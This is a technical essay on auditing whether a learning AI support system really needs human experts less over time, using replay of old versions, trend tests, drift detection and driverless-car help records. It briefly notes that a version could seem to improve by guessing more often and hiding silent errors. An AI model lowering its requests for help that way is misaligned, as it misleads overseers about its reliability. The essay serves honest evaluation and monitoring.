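| Version | Cases | Query rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20% |
| Old | New | 28% |
| New | New | 15% |

The log contains only the first and last rates, about 20% and 15%, a fall of 5 points. The replay shows that the old version would have asked for help on about 28% of the new cases. The change in the cases therefore added 8 points, and the change of version removed 13.

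Singh and colleagues use the same two steps to explain a model's errors. They first change the mix of cases, then change what happens to similar cases. Here the second step changes the software instead. Replay handles each question individually, so nobody has to think of separating customs questions from billing disputes.

Running the old version on the new questions also shows which ones the two versions handle differently. Suppose that out of 10,000 new questions, the old version would have referred 2,800 to experts and the new one referred 1,500, with 1,200 questions in both groups. The new version then answered 1,600 questions that the old one would have referred, and referred 300 that the old one would have answered. Staff can check a random sample of the 1,600 to find out whether the software has learned to answer them correctly.

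The 28% is what the old version would have done, which isn't always a good measure of how hard the new cases are. An old version that has never seen questions about business accounts may be wrongly confident about them and ask for help too rarely. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes a related problem with methods that swap models between data sets. In these methods, the extra errors a model makes outside the range of its training data can look like a real change in how cases relate to right answers.

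In a replay, a technical fault can also look like a change in the customers. Suppose the program that attaches a customer's order history to each question breaks down. Many questions now reach the software without that history, and both versions ask for help with them more often. An auditor relying on the replay would attribute the increase to harder cases, although the customers are asking the same things as before.

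*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. The test estimated the model's accuracy on new users by giving more weight to older users with similar recorded activity, a version of standardization. When users really had become less active, the estimate was off by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a simulated fault had replaced half of the activity records with zeros, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 if nothing was assumed to have changed. The paper's own method reproduces each observed fault on old data with known outcomes, which requires records of what the data pipeline did.

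### Why the new version should not run on the old cases

The fourth combination, the new version on the old cases, would be misleading because the new version has learned from those cases, though it would let the desk average over both orders, as Kitagawa did. If the staff answered 2,000 of the 10,000 old questions, the new version can look up all 2,000 replies word for word. It would ask about hardly any of those 2,000 questions, even if the replies were no help with new ones.

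The desk can make this comparison fair by setting aside a random tenth of the old cases, building a copy of the new version without the replies to those cases, and running the copy only on them. This slightly understates the benefit of learning, because the copy was built from fewer replies than the real version.

A system that learns continuously has the same problem within the new period. A copy saved at the end of September has already learned from September's replies, so the 15% should come from the log, where the software chose whether to ask each question before it received the reply.

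### Replaying a changed threshold

A new version usually differs from the old one in more than what it has learned from the staff. If someone also lowered the confidence the software needs to answer on its own, the desk must replay that change separately. Here are the query rates on the new cases for each combination:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 28% | 22% |
| New version | 19% | 15% |

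The fall from 28% to 15% now has two causes, the new version and the looser threshold. If the threshold changes first, it accounts for 6 points and the version for 7. If the version changes first, it accounts for 9 points and the threshold for 4. Averaging the two orders gives 8 points for the version and 5 for the threshold, so more than a third of the apparent learning came from the looser threshold.

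This takes no extra runs of the model if the log contains the scores, because the desk only has to compare them with a different threshold. The result is still approximate, since a score of 90% from the new version may not mean the same as 90% from the old one.

The desk can use a similar method to separate the effect of a new language model from what the system learned from the expert. If it bought a better model during the year, it can run that model with last year's stored replies and then with this year's. Only the difference between these two runs measures the learning.

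*TRACE* (2026) offers a different check for a company to run before it replaces a model. It calculates an upper limit on how much the error rate could change, with separate terms for the change of model, the shift in the cases and the risk that results on a sample do not hold more widely. The term for the change of model depends on how much the two models' outputs differ on the new cases. The desk could measure that difference by replay, without knowing the right answers.

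Rules that depend on earlier decisions, such as query budgets, need the cases in their original order. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) recommends replaying requests by their timestamps under the same fixed budgets. If the desk shuffled the questions, an old version limited to 50 queries might ask about different cases.

### Old versions that no longer exist

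Replay depends on the old version still behaving as it did, which is uncertain when the model runs on a supplier's computers. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, therefore does not guarantee exact replay of such models and treats running an old prompt a month later as a new experiment.

A model may change while its name stays the same. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) used a hosted model whose supplier does not identify the exact version. The paper therefore repeated 128 test cases after four days and found differences of less than half a percentage point, within the normal variation between runs. Results can vary more over longer periods. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested three models on four dates about two weeks apart. With identical settings, the accuracy gap between two levels of reasoning effort varied from date to date.

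A simple safeguard is to rerun the old version on the old cases before running it on the new ones. Its rate of asking for help should match the logged 20%, apart from random variation. If the rate is now 24%, the model or the system around it has changed, and the 28% on new cases is unreliable too. If the model's answers vary between runs, the desk can run each question several times and use the average.

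OpenAI's experience suggests that this check is worth the effort. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave by replaying recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write another. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. But differences between the replay and the live environment were a large source of error, and the main one for the kinds with the worst forecasts. Rates also often varied more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this.

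### Decisions that change what comes next

Replay is exact only up to the first point where the old version would have acted differently. Suppose the new version answers a customer's question about a refund, and the customer sends a follow-up. The old version would have passed the first question to the staff, who would have settled the matter, so the customer would never have sent the follow-up. It therefore makes no sense to count whether the old version would have asked for help with it.

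Even small differences can change how a conversation goes. *FIGS* (2026) compared pairs of ten-turn conversations between a language model and a simulated user that started from the same scenario. Only 2% of the pairs came out the same. The conversations split on average between the third and fourth turn, depending on the kind of difference.

The support desk should therefore compare the two versions on the first decision in each conversation. It can also ask what the old version would do at a later point, given everything that had happened up to then. This compares the two versions fairly in the same situation, but it does not give the old version's overall query rate, because the new version helped create that situation.

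Replaying past cases is harder when the agent uses tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of replay. One gives a different model the recorded results of each look-up, and the other repeats the look-ups in live systems. Replay from recorded results fails once the model requests a look-up that was not recorded. Live systems can answer any request, but they may have changed since the original run, and an agent that issues refunds cannot safely repeat its work.

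A system that keeps learning during the replay is even harder to evaluate. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presents a method for testing programs that choose news articles and learn from readers' clicks. The method uses a log entry only if the program under test picks the article that was shown, because the log doesn't record whether the reader would have clicked on a different one. The paper proves that this gives correct results on average if visits are independent and the logged articles were drawn at random with known probabilities. With 20 equally likely articles, the method uses about one entry in 20.

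Whether a stored version of the support desk's software asks for help depends only on the question, so the desk can check this without knowing any outcomes. But to find out how the old version would have developed if it had kept learning, the desk would need the staff's answers to every question on which *that version* would have asked for help. The log contains those answers only where the actual software asked or a random check took place. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) explains why skipping the other entries causes trouble in a changing environment. A news story stays current for between a few hours and two days. A program that sees only a twentieth of the visits has far fewer chances to learn about each story in that time, so the world seems to change about 20 times as fast.

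### What the log has to contain

All of these methods depend on information that the desk must record when the question arrives, because it usually cannot reconstruct it afterwards.

| Field | What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every case handled | One entry per question, including kept cases and those that went straight to the staff | Shares and query rates for each group |
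| Full input | The customer's message and, separately, everything the software looked up | Replay, sorting both periods by the same rules, and finding technical faults |
| Version | The model, its instructions, the stored replies and the query rule | Running the right copy |
| Threshold | The limit in force at that moment, and any remaining budget | Separating a changed rule from learning |
| Score | The software's confidence | Trying another threshold without running the model |
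| Decision | Whether the software asked, and its draft answer | The query rate, and comparison with the expert |
| Check probability | The chance of a random check, and whether one took place | Estimating silent errors |
| Expert | Who or what answered, and the answer | Detecting expert drift |
| Time | When the question and the answer arrived | Replay in the right order, and knowing what the software had learned by then |

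Many help-desk logs contain only the questions that reached the staff. In the two-year example, such a log would show complex questions rising from 40% of all queries to 84%. A manager might conclude that the software was failing on complex questions, even though its query rate on them had dropped by a third. Calculating that rate also requires the cases the software kept, which the log omits.

Storing every message in full may conflict with privacy rules or limits on how long a company can keep customers' data. In that case, the desk can run the old version alongside the new one from the start. Each new question goes to both, but only the new version's decision takes effect, and the log stores the old version's decision and score. The desk can delete the message later and still have the 28% figure. This also protects the desk if a supplier withdraws the old model, but it requires running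 two versions for as long as the comparison lasts.

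## Testing a log for a real downward trend

Chance alone can make a query rate fall for several months. Before the support desk looks for the cause of a decline, it should test whether the decline is larger than chance would produce. A separate test can then show whether the stream of cases changed over the same period.

### Where the queries fall in the log

Suppose the software asked the staff for help 48 times in 10,000 cases. If the query rate was steady, the queries should be spread evenly across the log, and their average position should be near case 5,000. If queries became rarer, more of them should fall near the start, and the average should be lower.

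The *Laplace test* compares this shift with the effect of chance. For n queries in a log of τ cases, the statistic is

(average position − τ/2) / (τ/√(12n))

The second bracket is the typical amount the average varies by chance, here 10,000/√576, or about 417 cases. If the average position is 4,000, the statistic is −1,000/417 = −2.4. If the query rate were steady, a value this low would occur only about 0.8% of the time.

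*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) explains why this works. If independent events occur at a steady rate and we know how many there were, their positions are like points drawn at random from the whole span. The formula assumes queries are rare, so at a query rate of 20% it overstates the effect of chance by about 12%, which makes the test slightly too cautious.

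Each query's position should be measured in cases rather than days, because a busy month can produce more queries even if the rate per case hasn't changed. The test should also include the cases after the last query. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, point out that ignoring the stretch after the last event can bias the result considerably. If the last query came at case 9,100 and 900 more cases followed without one, those 900 cases are evidence of a decline, and ending the log at the last query discards that evidence.

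A change in the mix of cases can also produce a trend. The desk can avoid this by numbering the cases separately within each kind of question and calculating one statistic per kind. It then adds the statistics and divides the sum by the square root of the number of kinds. For example, two kinds with statistics of −1.5 and −1.7, neither very convincing alone, give −2.3 together.

The Laplace test is designed to detect a trend in one direction. If queries become rarer until the summer and return to their old level by Christmas, their average position may still be the middle of the log, so the test can miss the change. Kvaløy and Lindqvist therefore favour an Anderson–Darling test for general use. It compares the whole running count of queries with a straight line, so it can detect a fall followed by a rise.

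### Queries that arrive in clusters

Suppose the desk's query rate was constant apart from 12 queries about the same fault, set off by a brief outage near case 1,000. If the other 36 queries have an average position of 5,000, the average for all 48 is 4,000 and the Laplace statistic is −2.4, the same result as for a steady decline.

Lewis and Robinson noticed such false trends in 1974 and proposed a correction, which Kvaløy and Lindqvist adapted to logs that cover a fixed span. The correction divides the Laplace statistic by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between queries (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The coefficient is about 1 when queries are rare and independent, and higher when they cluster. In the outage example it would be about 1.3, which would bring the statistic to −1.9.

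That still looks like a trend because the correction assumes each gap is independent of the one before, but an outage produces a dozen short gaps in a row. If the desk counts the outage as a single query, the statistic is −0.2. When clusters are harder to recognize, the desk can estimate the effect of chance by resampling whole blocks of the log, such as weeks, which keeps clusters together.

Clustering can also change the conclusion drawn from a real record. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, examined how often Waymo's test cars left automated mode per mile in California over two years. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as counts of independent events would. The estimated decline is 1.9 times its standard error (the typical error due to chance) if this extra variation is ignored, but 1.3 times if it is included, which is too small to distinguish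 from no change.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The simplest comparison is between the query rates of two periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p to rate q, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each period needs about

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

cases.

| Change in the query rate | Cases needed in each period | Expected queries in both periods together |
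|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 60 |
| 5% to 4% | 6,700 | 610 |
| 1% to 0.8% | 35,000 | 630 |
| 0.1% to 0.08% | 353,000 | 640 |

The last three rows each describe a fall of one-fifth, which takes a little over 600 queries to detect. Further progress therefore takes longer to confirm as a system improves and its queries become rarer. A desk with 10,000 questions a month would need to compare two periods of about three weeks each to detect a fall from 5% to 4%, and two periods of almost three years each to detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.08%. If queries cluster as much as the events in the Waymo record, the number of queries needed and the length of each period both double.

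A test can easily miss a real improvement if the log is too short. When a test finds no trend, the desk should report the smallest fall the test could have detected in that log.

### Fitting a curve to the decline

Reliability engineers often describe a machine that improves during testing with a *power-law process*. Applied to queries, it means that the expected number in the first t cases is

λ · t^β

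where λ sets the overall level. If β is 1, the query rate is constant. If β is below 1, queries become rarer, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent. Growth with the square root of the number of cases corresponds to β = 0.5.

NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an estimate for β that corrects for bias. (NIST writes b for this exponent and uses β for 1 − b.) If the queries came at positions t₁ to tₙ in a log of τ cases, the estimate is

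(n − 1) / (ln(τ/t₁) + ln(τ/t₂) + … + ln(τ/tₙ))

Early queries have large logarithms, so they lower the estimate. In NIST's example, a machine failed ten times in 1,500 hours, and the logarithms add up to 18.6, so the estimate is 9/18.6 = 0.48. With only ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for the exponent is wide, from about 0.26 to 0.92. If testing went on for ten times as long, the failure rate could therefore fall by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 5.5.

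A log might follow curves other than the power law. On a stationary stream, some systems' total queries grow only logarithmically, as the parcel software's did, while drift or noise can keep the query rate from falling below a floor. The next table shows three such curves fitted to the desk's 48 queries, each with an average position of 4,000. The middle column shows how many queries each curve predicts for each quarter of the log.

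| Curve | Expected queries per quarter of the log | Query rate at case 10,000 | Query rate at case 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic growth in total queries | 18.5, 12.5, 9.4, 7.6 | 0.28% | 0.04% |
| Power law with β = 2/3 | 19.0, 11.2, 9.4, 8.4 | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| Decline to a floor of 0.3% | 19.0, 11.8, 9.1, 8.1 | 0.31% | 0.30% |

Within the log, the curves' predictions for any quarter differ by at most about 1.3 queries, while chance would typically move each count by 3 or 4, so no test could tell the curves apart. But at case 100,000, the highest predicted query rate is eight times the lowest.

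Several curves can also fit a real log about equally well while predicting different futures. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted three standard curves to the Californian records of four driverless-car companies. They compared the curves by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and analysts usually treat a difference of less than 2 as a tie. For Waymo, the logarithmic curve scored 2,769.8 and the other two scored 2,769.7 and 2,770.6. If a company keeps driving the same distance each month, the logarithmic curve predicts that human takeovers will go on forever, while the other two predict that they will eventually stop. The best-fitting curve also differed between companies.

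Hong and colleagues then simulated records in which the true curve differed from the fitted one only towards the end. With few cars, their check usually accepted the wrong curve. This is a bad error for anyone who wants to extrapolate, because the forecast depends most on the end of the log.

Even a clear power law in a very long log would reveal little about the system. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, shows that three different mechanisms, including a stream with many rare kinds of case, produce indistinguishable power-law curves. In Novikov's model, the shape depends mainly on how often the different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a related problem long debated in psychology, that individual people may improve along exponential curves while their average looks like a power law.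 A desk's total query rate could also look like a power law if the rate for each kind of question fell exponentially, but at different speeds.

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the curve that fits best from the curve that predicts best. The support desk can look for the curve that predicts best by fitting each candidate to the first half of the log and comparing its forecast with the second half. This test doesn't protect against changes after the log ends. According to NIST's *NHPP power law*, the model assumes that engineers keep making improvements, and once they stop, the failure rate stays at its last level. If the desk stops storing replies or retraining its software, the curve no longer applies.

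### Testing whether the cases changed

A falling query rate is easier to interpret if the cases stayed the same. *Conformal test martingales* check this while the cases arrive, by betting against the assumption that the stream is exchangeable. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use them to decide when a model needs retraining. The procedure has four steps:

1. A fixed function gives each case a score, such as the distance between a question and the nearest one in a stored collection.
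2. The program compares the new score with all the scores so far, including the new one. The *p-value* is the share that are lower, with ties broken at random.
3. Before each case, the program bets on whether the next p-value, p, will be low or high. It starts with a wealth of 1. A bet on a low value multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, and a bet on a high value multiplies it by 0.5 + p.
4. The program raises an alarm if the wealth reaches a limit, such as 100.

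On an exchangeable stream, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both multipliers then average 1, so the program gains nothing on average, whichever way it bets. Mathematicians call such a fair game a *martingale*.

Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If the wealth starts at 1, the probability that it *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. For c = 100, this is 1%, no matter how long the test runs. If the program stopped betting at 100 and had more than a 1% chance of getting there, its average final wealth would be more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game where wealth is never negative.

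If the cases change, the p-values become unevenly distributed and the program can increase its wealth by betting on them. For example, if every p-value were 0.2 after a change, a bet on low values would multiply the wealth by 1.3 each time, so it would grow a hundredfold in 18 cases. Vovk and colleagues divide the wealth between betting low, betting high and not betting, so the program doesn't need the direction of the change in advance. They redistribute 1% of the wealth before each case.

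In one experiment, models learned to predict the quality ratings of white wines, and then the stream switched to red wines. With a limit of 100 and a neural network's prediction error as the score, the median alarm came after 55 red wines. With the distance to the nearest training wine as the score, it came after 29, even though this version used no quality ratings.

### Why the test should not use the learner's own queries

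The desk's record of queries is not exchangeable, even if the cases are. The parcel software, for instance, asks about most of its first parcels and hardly any later ones, so the order of queries and kept cases carries information. If this test were run on that record, it would eventually raise an alarm because the software had learned, even if nothing about the parcels had changed.

Confidence scores from software that keeps learning have the same defect. The test should instead use features of the cases, such as their length or position in an embedding, or scores from a frozen version of the software that the desk saves at the start. The frozen version must not have trained on any of the cases in the test, because its confidence on those would be unusually high.

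### Detecting a change that comes late

The basic test becomes less sensitive the longer it runs. Bets tend to lose wealth while nothing changes, and the program has to win that wealth back after a change. Each new case also joins the comparison group, so the changed cases eventually look normal.

Vovk and colleagues address the lost wealth with the CUSUM rule, which raises an alarm when the wealth has grown by a factor of c since *any* earlier point. The guarantee is then weaker, because although the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases, a false alarm may be certain to come eventually.

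Liu, Prinster and Orabona address both problems in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026). Their test compares every new case with a fixed reference set and makes a small deduction from each bet because this set is only a sample. It also divides the starting wealth among many betting strategies that begin at different times, so that one still has its full share when the change comes. When a change followed 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged cases, the test detected it two to five times faster than earlier tests did. The detection delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, which they prove is unavoidable for any test with a permanent limit on false alarms.

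### What the absence of an alarm leaves open

The stream may have changed even if the program raises no alarm. If the change happened before the test began, the later cases are all alike and there is nothing to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows this in simulations. Even when a change came shortly after the start and lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10%, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected it.

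The reference set may also be too small. Kuang and Xia (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that the size of the reference set limits the power of every test that makes no assumption about the distribution, no matter how many new cases are collected.

A test on case features also cannot detect concept drift. To detect it, the desk needs the right answers to a random sample of cases, which it can get by marking 2% of all cases at random as they arrive. The expert answers the marked cases that the software refers, and the marked cases it keeps go to the staff as random checks. The desk then uses the frozen version's errors on this sample as scores. It should not use referred cases alone, because a learning system refers different kinds of cases over time.

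An alarm doesn't always mean that something is wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the share of young adults among the patients rises, and the model handles that group well, an ordinary test may raise an alarm even though the predictions are still good. The *WATCH* method runs one test on the inputs alone and a second that uses the right answers and adjusts for mild changes in the inputs. If only the second test raises an alarm, the diagnosis is concept drift.

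### Seasons and late answers

A log that begins in the Christmas rush and ends in June may show a decline that reverses every winter. The desk should compare one December with the next and use whole weeks, since weekend questions may differ from weekday ones. With less than two years of data, it cannot separate a yearly pattern from a trend without making assumptions about that pattern. Seasonal data aren't exchangeable, so a conformal test may also raise an alarm when the first season ends.

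Slow answers raise the query rate. If a new fault appears and the staff take three hours to reply, 40 customers may ask about it before the software has an answer to learn from, which produces 40 queries instead of one. Hiring more staff could therefore reduce queries even if the software learns no more from each answer.

Delays can also distort the latest silent error rate. If staff confirm right answers quickly but take a week to settle suspected errors, the most recent week will look better than it was. The desk should date each random check by when the question was asked, and wait until all the checks for a period are complete before calculating its error rate.

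### Looking at the log every week

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the analyst decides in advance when to calculate it. A manager who looks every week and announces a decline as soon as a test is significant has a roughly 32% chance of at least one false alarm over about 50 equally spaced looks. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes looking at the data to decide on the sample size as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

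A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that *all* of them contain the true value. The manager can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs such intervals. Like ordinary intervals, they narrow roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

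The drawback of a confidence sequence is that it is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. For a query rate of 5% after 10,000 cases, the ordinary interval runs from 4.6% to 5.4%. A common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at about that point, runs from 4.3% to 5.7%.

The method can also compare an old version of the software with the current one by replay. For each new question, the desk records 1 if only the old version would have asked, −1 if only the current version asked, and 0 otherwise. Of the 10,000 questions in the earlier example, the old version would have referred 1,600 that the current one kept, and the current one referred 300 that the old version would have kept. The average difference is 13 percentage points, and the same type of sequence gives an interval from about 11.7 to 14.3 points. If queries cluster, the interval has to be wider.

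### An audit in order

The desk should choose its periods, tests and kinds of question in advance. If it tests 20 kinds of question separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it can expect about one false trend. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing for changes in the data and then for changes in performance, and the procedure below follows the same order.

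| Question | Conclusion if the answer is yes | Conclusion if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the log contain every case, including kept ones, with the version and threshold in force? | The desk can calculate query rates. | The desk can count queries but cannot say how the rate changed. |
| 2. Did the query rate fall by more than chance, after allowing for clusters and seasons? | Queries became rarer, for an unknown reason. | The log shows no decline larger than the smallest one it could detect. |
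| 3. Does a conformal test on case features or frozen scores raise an alarm? | The cases probably changed, and this may explain some or all of the fall. | The test found no change in these scores. Other changes remain possible. |
| 4. Do random checks show that silent errors did not rise by more than a limit set in advance? | The desk did not buy the fall with more silent errors than the limit allows. | Silent errors rose, or there were too few checks to tell. The desk must compare the versions at equal silent error rates. |
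| 5. With the same query rule, would the old version have asked more often about the new cases? | The new version needs the expert less often on these cases. | The fall came from easier cases or a changed rule. |
| 6. Does most of that difference disappear if the new version runs without the replies collected since the old one? | Queries fell mainly because the system learned from the expert. | A better model or another change to the software explains most of the difference. |
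| 7. Do all the curves that fit the log give similar forecasts? | The desk can plan staffing with that forecast while the stream and the learning process stay the same. | The desk should plan for the whole range of forecasts. |

If silent errors rose at step 4, the desk should use thresholds that equalize them in the step 5 replay. Otherwise, a version could pass just by guessing more often.

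## Help requests from robots and driverless cars

Since 2014, California has required companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report some of the help the cars need. These records show how far an outsider can test a company's claim that its system needs people less and less. They cover three kinds of help:

| Kind of help | Who decides that the car needs it | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|
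| Takeover by a safety driver | The driver, or software that detects a failure | Steers and brakes from inside the car |
| Question to a remote worker | The car | Gives advice, which the car may reject |
| Rescue on the road | The company, the police or firefighters | Drives the car away, tows it or restarts it |

A car makes a query in the strict sense only when it asks a remote worker for help. The remote worker sees only the cases the car sends, whereas a safety driver watches the whole journey, so many takeovers correct errors that the software made with high confidence. When a company removes its safety drivers, their takeovers stop immediately, and they no longer check the decisions the car makes without asking for help.

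### Takeovers by safety drivers

California calls a takeover a *disengagement*. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined this as deactivating the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safe operation required it.

In 2017, Waymo's cars drove more than 352,000 miles in California and engineers took control 63 times, or about once every 5,600 miles (Claims Journal, 2018). With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about once every 4,400 miles to once every 7,300, even if the takeovers were independent.

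Smaller companies' records are harder to interpret. According to Claims Journal (2020), the startup Zoox doubled its testing to more than 60,000 miles in 2019 and still had about one disengagement every 1,700 miles. This implies about 18 disengagements in 2018 and 35 in 2019. With counts this small, the true rate could have fallen by a third without the change being distinguishable from chance.

Apple went from one mile per disengagement to about 118 in the same year, a change far too large to be chance. But it also cut its testing miles sharply. If it dropped its most difficult routes, the rate would have improved without any learning, and the two averages are not enough to tell whether it dropped them.

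The reports also leave out a lot of driving. They exclude tests in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). If a company moves its easiest routes from testing to commercial service, the reports no longer cover those routes, and its disengagement rate may rise even though its cars are no worse.

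Driverless tests can instead make the takeover rate look too low. The companies reported more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 30, 2025. Nearly half of these, 4.192 million, had no safety driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dividing safety drivers' takeovers by all test miles would give a rate only a little more than half the real one.

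Statistical models do not remove these difficulties. The analysis by Pan and colleagues found no clear decline for Waymo after allowing for clustering, but it used this same record.

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that end the disengagement reports. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking among the new measures, some of which the department is phasing in. According to the California State Assembly, companies must report each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure. If a driver takes over from working software because its plan looks dangerous, that would have counted as a disengagement under the old rules, but it is unclear whether it counts now. Reported takeovers could therefore drop in 2026 because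 the definition changed, so the old and new figures should not be combined into one trend.

### What companies say about remote workers

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, per mile or per trip. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, answered that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called its figures confidential and said they could mislead because companies measure them differently. Markey's office concluded in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven had refused to disclose the rate.

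Waymo came closest to claiming that requests fall because the system improves. Its letter says that continuous software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that the company expects this to continue. The letter gives no rate for any date, so nobody outside the company can test the claim.

The answer would also depend on what counts as a request. According to the letter, Waymo's cars may ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before a worker answers. If a car sends 100 requests and settles 90 of them alone, a log of requests sent would show 100, but a log of answers used would show at most 10. If Waymo made its cars wait two seconds longer before asking, the number of requests sent would probably fall a lot, while the number of answers used would hardly change.

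Motional's published figure is a share of remote interactions, not a rate of requests. About 90% of these interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% did by 2026. Suppose its cars made 100 requests per 10,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, the total has fallen to about 11. If the 90 obstacle requests stayed the same, the total has risen to 1,500. Either change would produce the 6% share. Motional credits better lane changes and avoidance, and it says that plans reviewed by its remote workers can become training data, so its cars may well have learned from those workers. But the figure shows only that obstacles now account for a smaller share of remote interactions.

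Staff numbers are also a poor guide to how often cars ask for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. If each request took 30 seconds, the same staff could be answering one request every 3 miles, if they worked without pause, or one every 340 miles, if each agent answered one an hour.

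Remote workers can sometimes move a car as well as advise it. Tesla lets them drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. If a company used such tools more often, it could reduce rescues on the road even though its cars still depended on people just as much.

Remote advice can also be wrong. The senator's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. A request log would record this request as resolved by the expert.

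### Waymo's expansion in California

Another regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, collects better numbers. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies with passenger services to report *stoppage events*, in which a car has stopped and cannot proceed without outside help, either remote advice or a person on the spot. Companies must include stops of 30 seconds or more in monthly totals and provide a detailed entry for each stop of two minutes or more.

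This definition was a compromise. Companies wanted to report only the cars that someone had to retrieve, while San Francisco thought a record of every call for remote help could be useful. The definition leaves out requests that a car sends while moving and most requests that are answered quickly. A stop counts if the car waits 40 seconds for an answer but not if it waits 20, so hiring more agents could lower the count even if cars requested help just as often.

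Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 "remote assistance stops" in the third quarter of 2026, presumably under this definition. The table compares that quarter with the previous one. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes Hubbard gives.

| Waymo in California | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
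|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | about 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Share of miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Remote assistance stops per 100 rides | about 3.3 | about 4.0 |
| Collisions per million miles | about 10.3 | 6.0 |

The rate of help requests per mile did not change, but the rate per ride rose by about a fifth because the cars drove more empty miles for each ride. Both rates are correct, but the per-mile rate is a better measure of the cars' ability, since an empty car can get stuck too. Someone planning the number of remote workers needs the total number of requests, which grew by about 18%.

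The cars may have learned even though the rate per mile stayed flat, because the driving changed in at least three ways. First, the share of empty miles rose, which probably had only a small effect on the rate. This shift alone would have lowered the rate from 4.9 to 4.7 if cars needed help twice as often with a rider as without one, or raised it to 5.1 if they needed help half as often.

Freeways could matter more. Waymo stopped using them for over two months and began a gradual return at the end of July. The area in its reports also grew from 1,796 census tracts in 5 counties to 6,298 in 18. That growth mostly shows where Waymo may go, since the public version doesn't show the number of trips in each tract. Some cars may already have been driving in the added tracts without riders.

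Waymo's cars face new kinds of situations as the company expands. Waymo told the senator in February that its fleet operated in six US cities. By August it was deploying cars to 15, and they kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The flat overall rate could therefore hide either progress or decline on familiar streets.

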